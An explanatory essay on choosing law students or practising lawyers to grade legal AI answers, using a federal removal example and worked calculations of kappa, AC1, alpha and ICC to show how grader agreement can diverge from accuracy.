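# Who should grade legal AI outputs: law students, practising lawyers, and what their agreement shows

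## What a grader of legal AI output has to decide

Legal AI systems are language models, or products built on them, that answer questions of law, find authorities and draft documents. A computer can check some of this work, such as multiple-choice answers. But lawyers and clients mostly want prose that applies law to facts. Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, that no answer key can list every acceptable text. So developers and researchers ask people to grade a sample of the answers. These graders may be law students, law graduates, professors or practitioners (licensed lawyers in practice). Their grades determine which system ranks first on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Researchers also use the grades to check AI judges, language models that grade other models' output.

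All of this assumes that graders notice when an answer is wrong. It is much less clear which graders can notice an application error, meaning a mistake in applying a correctly stated rule to the facts, or how much it proves when two graders give the same verdict.

### The removal example

Suppose a citizen of Arizona who works as a supplier sues a Nebraska company in a Nebraska state court. The supplier claims $200,000 for breach of contract, relies only on state law, and has served the company with the court papers. The company asks an AI system whether it can move the case to federal court, which US lawyers call removal. The AI answers yes. It cites 28 U.S.C. 1332(a), under which federal courts can hear suits between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake, and notes that the parties come from Arizona and Nebraska and the claim is for $200,000.

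Everything up to the conclusion is right, but the correct answer is no. *Snap Removal in the Eighth Circuit*, a law review note, gives the rule on parties from different states (diversity jurisdiction) in almost the same terms. But section 1441(b)(2) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code forbids removal when diversity is the only basis for federal jurisdiction and any defendant "properly joined and served" is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Lawyers call this the forum-defendant rule. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Nebraska, explained the reason for it in *Holbein v. TAW Enterprises, Inc.* (2020). Diversity jurisdiction exists to protect outsiders from local prejudice, and a Nebraska company in a Nebraska court is not an outsider.

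Current systems make errors of this kind. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model variants on problems drawn from Chinese judgments and found five recurring faults, including omitting an operative condition and jumping from an abstract rule to a conclusion without mapping the facts to the rule. The faulty answers cited plausible rules in fluent prose, but they relied on an over-broad rule, left out a condition or assumed a fact that nobody had supplied. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) sorted the errors older models made on civil procedure questions written for law students. One of its categories, a wrong conclusion from incomplete premises, fits the removal answer exactly. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) compares the danger to a logic error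 in software, where the program runs and the output looks reasonable, so it is hard even to recognise that something went wrong.

### Four jobs inside one grade

A grader who marks the removal answer "correct" or "incorrect" is really answering four questions at once.

| Job | Result for the removal answer | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | Pass: section 1332(a) is real | A database and a minute |
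| Does the source support the claim? | Pass: it contains the diversity rule and the $75,000 threshold | Close reading |
| Is the rule complete? | Fail: the forum-defendant rule is missing | Doctrine, usually learned in a course |
| Does the rule, applied to these facts, give this result? | Fail: the company is at home in Nebraska and the supplier has served it | Doctrine, plus a feel for which facts matter, often from practice |

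Looking up a citation takes hardly any legal training, but studies do not always grade it separately from the harder work. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), which tests AI on an exam for advocates at India's Supreme Court, gives graders one criterion for whether cited authorities exist and are relevant, and another for whether principles are stated correctly and applied properly to the facts. The removal answer would do well on one half of that second criterion and badly on the other, and a single mark would not show which.

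Checking whether a source supports a claim is slower. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) call an answer misgrounded when it misinterprets the source it cites for a key proposition, or cites one that does not apply. They checked for this only in answers they had already judged correct, so someone first had to determine what the law was.

Neither the lookup nor the close reading will expose the error in the removal answer. As the Eighth Circuit noted, Congress put the provisions on jurisdiction and removal in separate chapters of the code, so a grader who opens section 1332 to check the citation will find no forum-defendant rule there. Close reading cannot reveal that a rule from elsewhere is missing; the grader has to know, or suspect, that it exists. A careful grader might ask where the right of removal comes from, find section 1441(a), see that it begins with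 an "except" clause, and read on.

Completeness and application need separate checks, as small changes to the example show. If the AI had recited the forum-defendant rule in full and then concluded that the company may remove because it sells its goods in all fifty states, the rule would be complete but the application wrong. If the supplier had instead added a genuine claim under a federal statute, diversity would no longer be the sole basis for removal, so the rule would not apply and "yes" would be right. A grader who remembers only that home-state defendants cannot remove would mark that correct answer wrong.

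Whether the home-state defendant has been served can also matter. In *Anderson v. Atrium Medical Corp.* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, one defendant removed the case to federal court before the plaintiff had served the home-state defendant. Lawyers call this snap removal. The judge allowed it, in line with three federal appeals courts. According to *Snap Removal*, a case tracker by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Third Circuit has allowed it even where the home-state company was the only defendant, but the Eleventh Circuit rejected a removal by a home-state defendant in 2014. If the example had not said whether the supplier had served the company, the best answer would depend on the court.

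Timing also matters. Section 1447(c), in the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* (2018), gives the plaintiff 30 days from the notice of removal to object to any defect other than a lack of subject-matter jurisdiction, the court's basic power over that type of case. In *Holbein*, an Arizona citizen sued his former employer, a Nebraska corporation, in a Nebraska court. The company removed the case, claiming that it raised a question of federal law. That ground failed on appeal, and the company admitted that the forum-defendant rule would have blocked removal for diversity. But the plaintiff did not object until oral argument on appeal, and the full court held that he had lost the right to do so. A litigator grading the removal answer might therefore want it to say both that the company has no right to remove and that, if it does so anyway and the supplier doesn't object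 within 30 days, the case stays in federal court.

This is the sort of thing people mean by knowledge gained in practice, but a student who has read section 1447 also knows the deadline. Practice probably adds the habit of asking what happens next. Knowledge gained in practice can also go out of date. Until *Holbein*, in December 2020, Eighth Circuit precedent treated a breach of the forum-defendant rule as a defect that nobody could waive, although nine other circuits disagreed. A Nebraska lawyer who learned the point before then and never checked it again would confidently grade this detail wrongly.

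A grader also has to check the reasoning behind the final yes or no. In *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (2024), an entry in a competition on US civil procedure questions, two legal experts reviewed 16 answers in which a now obsolete model had picked the right option. The model's explanation did not match the expert analysis in eight of them, which is a large share, though the sample is tiny.

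### Who does the grading

The two legal experts in that exercise were a law professor and a J.D. candidate (a student on the standard US law degree). Labels in this field are often this loose, and "expert" may mean anyone from a first-year law student up.

Differences within each group matter as much as the group labels. A first-year student in the United States has usually just taken civil procedure and little else. A final-year student has studied more subjects and may have worked in a law firm or a clinic. Graduates have finished the degree but are not yet licensed. Junior practitioners spend much of the day on research and first drafts, which is close to what legal AI produces, while senior ones are more used to judging other people's drafts. Specialists know one field in depth. Professors know doctrine and have marked hundreds of scripts, but may never have filed a notice of removal.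 Researchers have used both students and practitioners as graders. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), an evaluation of AI on Vietnamese law, five law students rated the answers and labelled the errors. Han and colleagues used two practising Chinese lawyers who had not helped build the benchmark.

Students cost less than practising lawyers and are easier to find. Koenecke and colleagues describe expert labelling of legal texts as costly and slow, and the cost multiplies because experts disagree, so several must label each item and then reconcile their differences. Al Zubaer (2026), in *GradeLegal*, reports a shortage of qualified graders for German law exams, which already delays feedback. Students may also be better at grading some answers. The fault in the removal answer is a gap in doctrine, and somebody who sat a civil procedure exam last term may spot it faster than a tax partner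 who last thought about removal twenty years ago. Practitioners specialise, even though their licence covers every field, and a benchmark can include many fields outside their specialty. The court cases in *LegalScope*, for example, run from tort and contract to criminal law and intellectual property.

Defenders of practitioners reply that recognising a wrong answer is harder than knowing the rule. A course tends to present removal under the heading "removal", with the exceptions listed below it, but a client's question has no such heading. Koenecke and colleagues argue that telling what is true from what is merely plausible takes years of training and experience. They expect a trained lawyer to notice, for example, that a model has retrieved documents from another jurisdiction. Mik (2024) argues in *Caveat Lector* that less competent readers will detect fewer of a model's false statements,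 though she concedes that even experienced lawyers may mistake fluency for legal expertise. Both sources argue from the nature of the task, and neither measured anyone's detection rate. Experiments that set students, lawyers and judges the same problem bear more directly on whether fresh doctrine or experience helps more in spotting an application error.

### Reference answers, rubrics and blind grading

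What a grader has to decide depends largely on whether they have a reference answer, which an expert writes in advance for graders to compare with the outputs. For the removal question, it might read, "No; section 1441(b)(2) bars removal, because the company is a citizen of Nebraska and the plaintiff has served it." A first-year student who has this answer can see at once that the AI's "yes" is wrong, because the expert has already done the hard part of the work.

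It remains, however, in the exam questions in *LegalScope*, where graders score answers from 0 to 4 against a reference. A 2 means the answer has relevant legal content but applies it incompletely, and a 0 means it is wrong or irrelevant. The removal answer fits both descriptions, so one competent grader could give it a 2 and another a 0 using the same reference.

A reference answer can also be too narrow. Mik stresses that many legal questions have more than one acceptable answer, and under German examination law an examiner must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Nagl warns that a single reference answer ties grading to one solution path. If the removal question did not mention service, an answer of "yes, provided the company acts before the supplier serves it" would be defensible in several circuits, but a grader who followed the reference word for word would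 mark it wrong.

A rubric breaks the expected answer into criteria, often with points. A rubric for the removal question might give two points for the diversity rule, one for the $75,000 threshold, four for the forum-defendant rule and its application, and one for the 30-day limit. The AI's answer would then score three out of eight. If the rubric left out the forum-defendant rule, the same answer would score three out of four, even from a careful grader. Writing good rubrics takes time. Nagl cites a Chinese benchmark of practice tasks on which each item, including its rubric, took experts about three hours. Rubrics do bring graders' scores closer together. In a German mock exam in public law that Nagl also reports, the spread between graders was 5.25 points in the group without a grading scheme and 2.94 in the group with one.

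The wording of a rubric also affects the scores. Han and colleagues had an AI judge score the same 200 answers under three successive versions. The average was 76.8 out of 100 with a simple checklist, 56.3 with a strict version that had heavy penalties for ordinary omissions, and 71.3 with the version they kept. A practising lawyer had given those answers an average of 75.5. The checklist came closest to that figure, but averages can match even when many individual answers are misjudged. Han and colleagues dropped the checklist because it produced so many high scores that the strong models bunched near the top.

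Blind grading hides information that could sway the grader. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, each grader received two anonymous scripts, one by an AI and one by a top-scoring human candidate. Han and colleagues hid the names of the models, the automatic scores and the other lawyer's ratings. Hiding the other grader's ratings matters most for any later claim about agreement, because graders drift towards a grade they have already seen. Even with blinding, a grader who has read enough AI prose may guess the author from the style.

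### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or parallel gradings give the same result. Legal grading has a poor record of reliability. Nagl reports a study of 15 scripts from a German mock exam for beginners, each marked by 15 or 16 graders who had the model solution but no point scheme. On a scale with a maximum of 18 points, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average.

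Validity is how far a grade measures what it is meant to measure, which here is whether the answer gets the law right. Two students who have both forgotten the forum-defendant rule might each check the removal answer's citation, read section 1332, follow the arithmetic and mark the answer correct. They would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Two litigators might both see the error but agree less, because one fails the answer and the other awards half marks for its accurate statement of diversity jurisdiction. The students would still score higher on statistics that measure how closely two graders match, such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

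Nagl writes that "consistency is not validity". Reliability still matters, because when sixteen correctors give grades spread across six points, most of them must be some way off the right grade, whatever it is. But graders can also be consistent for bad reasons. Nagl collects studies in which grades rose with the length of an answer and the amount of legal jargon in it, and a language model easily produces both.

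## How agreement between graders is calculated

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict, including matches that happen by chance. A University of York handout describes a panel whose members judged cases "appropriate" or "inappropriate" and agreed with one another between 60% and 82.5% of the time. If each member had chosen 80% of cases at random to call appropriate, any two would still have agreed on 68% on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Readers therefore need to know how often the panel chose "appropriate" to tell whether its members agreed more than they would have by chance.

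### Cohen's kappa

The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is raw agreement. Expected agreement is how often the two graders would match if each flagged as many errors as they actually did but placed the flags at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when graders match less often than chance predicts (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

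Here are two invented sets of 100 AI answers, each marked by two graders.

| | Case A: errors common | Case B: errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders mark "error" | 40 | 2 |
| Both mark "no error" | 40 | 78 |
| Only the first marks "error" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second marks "error" | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

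In case A, each grader flags half the answers. By chance, they would both flag 25% of them (0.5 × 0.5) and both pass another 25%, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

In case B, each grader flags 12 answers and passes 88. By chance, they would both flag about 1.4% of answers (0.12 × 0.12) and both pass about 77.4% (0.88 × 0.88), so expected agreement is 0.789. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05. The graders disagree on 20 answers in both cases, but kappa drops from a decent level in case A to nearly zero in case B.

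### Why rare errors push kappa down

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, treated this as a paradox, and statisticians now call it the prevalence effect. It matters for legal AI because good systems get most answers right. If application errors occur in one answer in twenty, a random sample of outputs will look like case B. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, shows the effect. Two annotators checked a language model's output, most of which was correct, and kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one annotator picked the common label every time.

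Kappa can fall when errors are rarer, even if the graders are just as accurate. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived a formula for kappa from the graders' accuracy and the share of positive cases, which here are answers containing an error. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of faulty answers and pass 90% of sound ones, and make their mistakes independently (real graders often make the same ones). Their raw agreement is 0.82 regardless of how many answers contain an error. Kappa is 0.64 if half the answers contain an error, but 0.25 if one in twenty does.

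The low kappa is more than an artefact, because it reflects the fact that a flag from either grader is now much weaker evidence of an error. With five faulty answers in a hundred, each of these graders will flag about 14 on average, of which 9.5 are false alarms. In case B, the graders flagged 22 different answers between them and agreed on two, when luck alone would have produced one or two. Their 78 joint passes are little evidence of whether they can find an error, which is what matters in a study of application errors.

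### Gwet's AC1 and the meaning of "chance"

Gwet proposed replacing kappa with AC1, which has the same form but calculates expected agreement differently. He reasoned that graders agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that a lopsided split of verdicts suggests little guessing. With two possible verdicts, expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of answers the graders flag. In case A that is 0.50, so AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. In case B it is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.21, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.75.

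So two respectable coefficients give 0.05 and 0.75 for case B. Defenders of AC1 point to its stability. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) compared the two on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients and found AC1 more stable. Gwet was one of the paper's four authors.

The drawback of AC1's steadiness is that it can stay high even when a grader doesn't read the answers. Suppose the second grader in case B passes all 100 answers unread, while the first still flags 12. Raw agreement rises to 0.88. Kappa drops to 0, which seems fair, since the second grader has contributed no information. AC1 rises to 0.86, higher than when both graders were reading the answers. If both pass everything unread, AC1 is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. AC1 is similarly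 high in Gwet's own example, where two raters classify 125 people, agree on 118 positives and never agree on a negative. It comes to 0.94, and Gwet considers the raters' reliability high.

Gwet also assumed that any rating that isn't a guess is correct. This assumption fits legal grading poorly, because a grader who has forgotten the forum-defendant rule can confidently pass a wrong answer about removal.

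Kappa's assumption is also unrealistic, because no grader hands out a fixed number of flags at random. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that expected agreement is never observed and depends on the model of random labelling the statistician chooses. It cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured and does not fix the problems with kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* adds that AC1's expected agreement can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters classify entirely at random.

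Kappa comes closer to measuring whether graders can tell faulty answers from sound ones, but it is unstable when few answers are faulty. AC1 stays close to raw agreement when errors are rare, which hides how little the graders agreed about the errors themselves. The four counts in the table are more informative than either coefficient.

### Scores on a scale

Many evaluations ask for a score and not a verdict. For ordered scores, weighted kappa gives partial credit to near misses. It uses the same formula as kappa, except that each pair of scores counts as agreement to a degree between 0 and 1. With linear weights the credit falls in proportion to the distance between the scores. The common alternative is quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026), a paper on software privacy, writes out as:

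credit = 1 − (difference between the two scores / range of the scale)²

With quadratic weights on a scale from 0 to 4, scores one point apart get 0.94 credit for agreement, scores two points apart get 0.75, and scores four points apart get none. With linear weights, scores two points apart get only 0.50.

If one grader gives the removal answer a 2 on the *LegalScope* scale and the other gives it a 0, quadratic weights count the scores as three-quarters in agreement, even though the graders disagree about whether the client can rely on the answer. Weighted kappa suits scales whose steps are roughly equal, but on a legal scale the step from "wrong" to "right but incomplete" often matters more than the others.

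Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of graders, copes with missing grades, and works for categories, ranks or numerical scores. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha's expected disagreement is calculated by pooling everyone's grades and drawing pairs at random. This is useful when, say, nine practitioners each grade only the answers in their own field, so that every answer has two or three grades and no two graders have marked the same set. The prevalence effect still affects alpha. Observed disagreement is 20% in both cases, but expected disagreement is 50% in the balanced set (case A) and 21% in the lopsided one (case B), so alpha is 0.60 for case A and 0.06 for case B.

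For numerical marks, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the marks that comes from the answers themselves:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + leftover noise)

Suppose one grader gives five answers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, and a stricter colleague gives them 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The variance between answers is 10, the variance between graders is 2 and there is no noise, so the absolute-agreement version of the ICC is 10/12, or 0.83. The consistency version leaves the variance between graders out of the denominator and gives 1. The consistency version is enough if the marks are only used to rank five AI systems. But if 5 points is a pass, the absolute-agreement version is the one to report, because the graders disagree about whether the middle answer passes.

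James lists six common forms of the ICC. They differ in whether the graders are treated as a sample from a wider population and in whether the figure describes one grader's marks or the average of several. Readers need to know which form a paper used to interpret a figure such as "ICC = 0.83". The ICC also has a version of the prevalence effect. If all the answers are about equally good, the variance between answers is small, and even careful graders get a low ICC.

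Some papers report Cronbach's alpha as agreement. It has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha beyond the Greek letter. Psychologists use it to ask whether the questions in a test hang together, and in a grading study each grader takes the place of a question. When the graders' marks are equally spread out, it is:

Cronbach's alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their marks. Correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness, so the two graders above get a Cronbach's alpha of 1 without once giving an answer the same mark. And the figure grows with the number of graders. If marks correlate at a feeble 0.3, five graders reach 0.68 and ten reach 0.81. That is a fair estimate of how consistently the average of ten such graders would rank the answers, but it does not show that any two of them agree.

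When graders are asked to find the errors or issues in a text, they have no fixed list of items to mark. Kappa depends on the number of items neither grader marked, which can't be counted in this case. Researchers then use F1, which for two graders is twice the number of items both found, divided by the sum of the numbers each found. If one grader lists 47 issues and another lists 37, all of them among the 47, F1 is (2 × 37) / (47 + 37), or 0.88.

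### How many answers it takes

A coefficient from a small sample can be a long way from the value a larger sample would give. Medical Algorithms, an online collection of clinical formulas, gives the approximate standard error of kappa as:

standard error = √[observed × (1 − observed) / (N × (1 − expected)²)]

where N is the number of answers. A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of kappa. Halve every count in case A, so that the graders have marked 50 answers, and kappa is still 0.60. The standard error is √(0.16 / 12.5) = 0.113, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.82. With the full 100 answers it runs from 0.44 to 0.76. Getting it down to 0.1 either side would take about 246 answers, each marked twice, which is a lot of lawyers' time.

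The formula is crude for lopsided tables like case B because it treats expected agreement as exactly known. A bootstrap, which redraws the sample thousands of times and recalculates kappa each time, is safer. With both methods, the interval for case B includes zero.

*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) shows how imprecise kappa can be when the sample is small. Three annotators coded newspaper articles, and each pair had 40 articles in common. One pair agreed on 75% of them and had a kappa of 0.47, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73. Another pair agreed on 95% and had a kappa of 0.90. Reporting only the pooled kappa of 0.74 would hide that the first pair agreed much less than the other two.

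The number of graded answers can also overstate how much evidence a study has. If ten AI systems answer the same 20 questions, a grader marks 200 answers, but one who misunderstands a question may misgrade all ten answers to it. The effective sample size is then closer to 20 than 200, so a bootstrap should resample whole questions rather than individual answers.

### Where "almost perfect" comes from

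Papers often describe kappa values with labels from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values below 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none.

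The two neurologists agreed on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, which gives a kappa of about 0.21, labelled "fair". A different diagnosis for one or two patients could have changed the label to "slight". The interval for the 50-answer version of case A covers four labels, from "fair" to "almost perfect".

The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents the labels alongside a version by Altman, who calls 0.61 to 0.80 "good", and advises that how much agreement is enough depends on how the assessment will be used. A kappa of 0.7 might be enough for sorting answers into rough groups but far too low for certifying that a system misses no exceptions. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the labels to AC1 at all. Case B illustrates the problem, since its agreement would be "slight" by kappa and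 "substantial" by AC1.

Legal researchers still rely on Landis and Koch's labels for kappa values. Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, used a language model to sort 2.9 million sentences from US Supreme Court opinions into six types, such as fact, rule and analysis. To check the results, two expert annotators independently classified 600 of them. They agreed on 87.3%, with a kappa of 0.85. Wang and colleagues call this "almost perfect", citing Landis and Koch, and conclude that it confirms the quality of the annotation.

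The paper gives no confidence interval for kappa, but the standard formula with 600 sentences gives roughly 0.82 to 0.88, so the sample is not too small. How it was drawn is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues drew 100 sentences of each type, although "issue" sentences make up 2.1% of the corpus and "analysis" sentences 27.6%. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that non-random sampling can bias an agreement estimate substantially. A balanced sample keeps the agreement expected by chance low, at about 0.17. If raw agreement stayed the same, the corpus's real mix would raise chance agreement to 0.24 and lower kappa only slightly, to 0.83. In the Texas criminal cases that the same team used for training, 61.9% of sentences are facts, so the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 and lower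 the label to "substantial". Raw agreement might not stay the same, however, because a natural sample contains more sentences that are hard to classify as either rule or analysis.

Labels can also be wrong even when kappa is good. Nine trained students labelled the Texas sentences, and differences were settled by majority vote and, where necessary, adjudication. Wang and colleagues later reviewed 4,042 of those gold labels, using GPT-4 and manual review, and estimated that 19.4% were wrong.

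### When nearly every score is high

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) encountered the prevalence effect with legal experts as graders in *From Judgments to Issues*. They used a language model to split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise the facts, reasoning and outcome of each. Two annotators with PhDs in tax law then scored the same 28 issues from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Nearly all the scores were 4s and 5s.

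Piccioli and colleagues' main measure was AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. It was never below 0.93. They put weighted kappas in an appendix, where the picture is very different:

| Quality scored | Same score | AC2 | Kappa, quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 89.3% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Generality of the issue | 64.3% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Account of the judge's reasoning | 89.3% | 0.98 | 0.13 |
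| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Outcome | 100% | 1.00 | undefined |

The paper calls kappa "unstable and not informative on its own" in these conditions, and the table supports the claim of instability, since the lowest raw agreement appears alongside one of the higher kappas. For the outcome, both experts gave every issue a 5, so kappa is undefined because the scores don't vary.

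Kappa is negative for the form of the summary because the two experts never marked down the same one. The averages and agreement rate that Piccioli and colleagues report are possible only if one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave a 4 to two different summaries, and every other score was a 5. The AC2 of 0.98 accurately reflects that both experts thought the summaries were well written, but it is not evidence that they can recognise the same weak summary. The data cannot show that they fail to recognise it either, because with so few low marks, chance would have produced an overlap less than a third of the time.

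The account of the judge's reasoning comes closest to applying law to facts, and the same caution applies there. The experts gave the same score on 25 of 28 issues, which is reassuring about the model's typical output. But testing whether two tax lawyers would catch the same faulty reasoning would require a sample with more faulty reasoning in it.

### What a paper has to report

The full table of how the graders' verdicts matched is the most useful thing a paper can print, because a reader can calculate raw agreement, kappa and AC1 from it. With two possible verdicts, the table contains only four numbers. Papers often give much less. James cites Klie and colleagues, who reviewed 591 language datasets and found that many report kappa-type figures without accounting for lopsided categories, sample size or the annotators' expertise.

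Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, recommend considering kappa alongside raw agreement and the highest kappa the graders could have reached given how many answers each of them flagged. If a strict practitioner flags 12 answers out of 100 and a lenient student flags two, kappa cannot exceed 0.26, even if the practitioner flagged both of the student's. Flight and Julious also suggest an adjusted kappa, which is twice the raw agreement minus one when there are two possible verdicts. It is 0.60 for both case A and case B, and it adds nothing to the raw figure because it is calculated from that figure alone.

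A report of agreement between graders has to name the coefficient and its version (linear or quadratic weights, absolute agreement or consistency, one grader's marks or an average), and give a confidence interval and the number of answers and graders. Readers need to know how the researchers chose the answers, since a sample balanced between faulty and sound outputs can produce a much higher kappa than a random one. They also need to know who the graders were, whether they could see each other's marks, and whether the figure was calculated before or after they discussed their differences. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* reports most of this in one small table, which gives the number of articles, raw agreement, kappa and its interval, AC1 and the share of positive cases, with a note that the figures come from before adjudication.

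For case B, a usable report might read: "Two final-year law students independently marked 100 answers drawn at random from the system's output. Each flagged 12 as containing an error. They agreed on 80 answers, but only two of the 22 flagged answers were flagged by both (kappa 0.05, AC1 0.75)."

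## Why graders can agree and be wrong

The formula for kappa uses only the graders' verdicts, not the correct legal answers, but people still read kappa as a measure of correctness. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) quote a coding manual for dialogue that recommends kappa to "assess labelling accuracy". An example with invented numbers shows how much agreement and accuracy can differ.

### A shared blind spot in numbers

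Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers and 20 of them contain an application error. In 16 of those, the AI has missed an exception such as the forum-defendant rule. Two students took the same course, which never covered the exception, and both flag the same 4 faulty answers and pass the other 96. Two practising lawyers know the exception, but each catches 80% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The lawyers' mistakes are independent of each other.

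The students agree on every answer, so their kappa is 1.0. Their sensitivity, the share of faulty answers they flag, is 4 out of 20, or 20%. They are right about those 4 answers and the 80 sound ones, which makes their accuracy 84%.

Each lawyer catches 16 of the 20 faulty answers and correctly passes 76 of the 80 sound ones, so each has an accuracy of 92%. Because their slips are independent, the chance that both catch a given error is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and 64% of 20 is 12.8. The other expected counts follow in the same way:

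| | 20 faulty answers | 80 sound answers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lawyers flag | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Only one flags | 6.4 | 7.6 | 14 |
| Both pass | 0.8 | 72.2 | 73 |

The lawyers agree on 86 of the 100 answers. Each flags 20, so their expected agreement by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.56.

Anyone choosing graders by kappa would hire the students, who miss four times as many errors as the lawyers. The accuracy figures understate this gap, because a grader who passed all 100 answers without reading them would still score 80%. The lawyers' disputes are also useful, because if a third lawyer settled all 14 correctly, only one answer in the set would still have the wrong verdict, on average. The students have no disputes, so nobody would recheck the 16 errors they missed.

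Extra graders help only if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of five lawyers who make different mistakes would catch 94% of the errors, but a vote of five students from the same course who make the same mistakes would still catch only 20%.

The roles can easily be reversed. Suppose two lawyers still apply the rule on waiver that *Holbein* overturned, and grade another 100 answers, 20 of them faulty. Both pass the 12 faulty answers that repeat the old rule and flag the 10 sound answers that state the new one. Their kappa is 1.0, but their accuracy is 78%. Two students who learned the current rule last term and make only unrelated mistakes could have the 92% accuracy and the kappa of 0.56. Lawyers can also make the same errors because they share a habit, such as checking only the sum in dispute and the parties' home states.

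Something similar happens with real graders. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. For coherence, the average rating had high reliability within each panel (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers), but the correlation between the two panels' averages was only 0.04. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The panels also followed different procedures, since the experts saw one another's first-round scores before their second round, but the two panels still cannot both have measured the same quality well.

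### What disagreement proves

Disagreement gives firmer information about accuracy than agreement does. Suppose every answer has one right verdict, "error" or "no error", and two graders differ on a share d of the answers. Wherever they differ, exactly one of them is wrong. Where they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. If b is the share on which both are wrong, their error rates add up to d + 2b, so:

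average error rate = d/2 + b

The share of answers that both lawyers grade wrongly, b, cannot be negative, so their average error rate is at least d/2, half the share on which they differ. They differ on 14% of answers, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 93%, whichever lawyer is right each time. Their average accuracy is 92% because they are both wrong on another 1%.

We cannot tell from the verdicts what b, the share both graders get wrong, is. It can be anything from zero to the whole agreed share. Average accuracy therefore lies between d/2 and 1 − d/2, where d is the share on which the graders disagree. That range is 7% to 93% for the lawyers and 0% to 100% for the students, who never disagree. Less disagreement raises the maximum and lowers the minimum by the same amount. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) give the example of two annotators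 who always answer a yes-or-no question wrongly and so agree perfectly. They conclude that high agreement is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good labels.

To get a floor that is any use, one has to assume something about how the graders' mistakes overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. They use it for pairs of language models that check claims, but it holds for any two graders:

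share of errors both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √[m₁(1 − m₁)] × √[m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of faulty answers that each grader misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. The lawyers each miss 20%, so the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16r, which rises from 4% when r is 0 to 20% when r is 1.

Shared mistakes also raise kappa. If the two lawyers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, as do their false alarms, and each lawyer is still 92% accurate, they differ on 7 answers and kappa rises from 0.56 to 0.78. A paper would report the higher kappa as an improvement, although the number of errors that both lawyers miss has tripled from 0.8 to 2.4.

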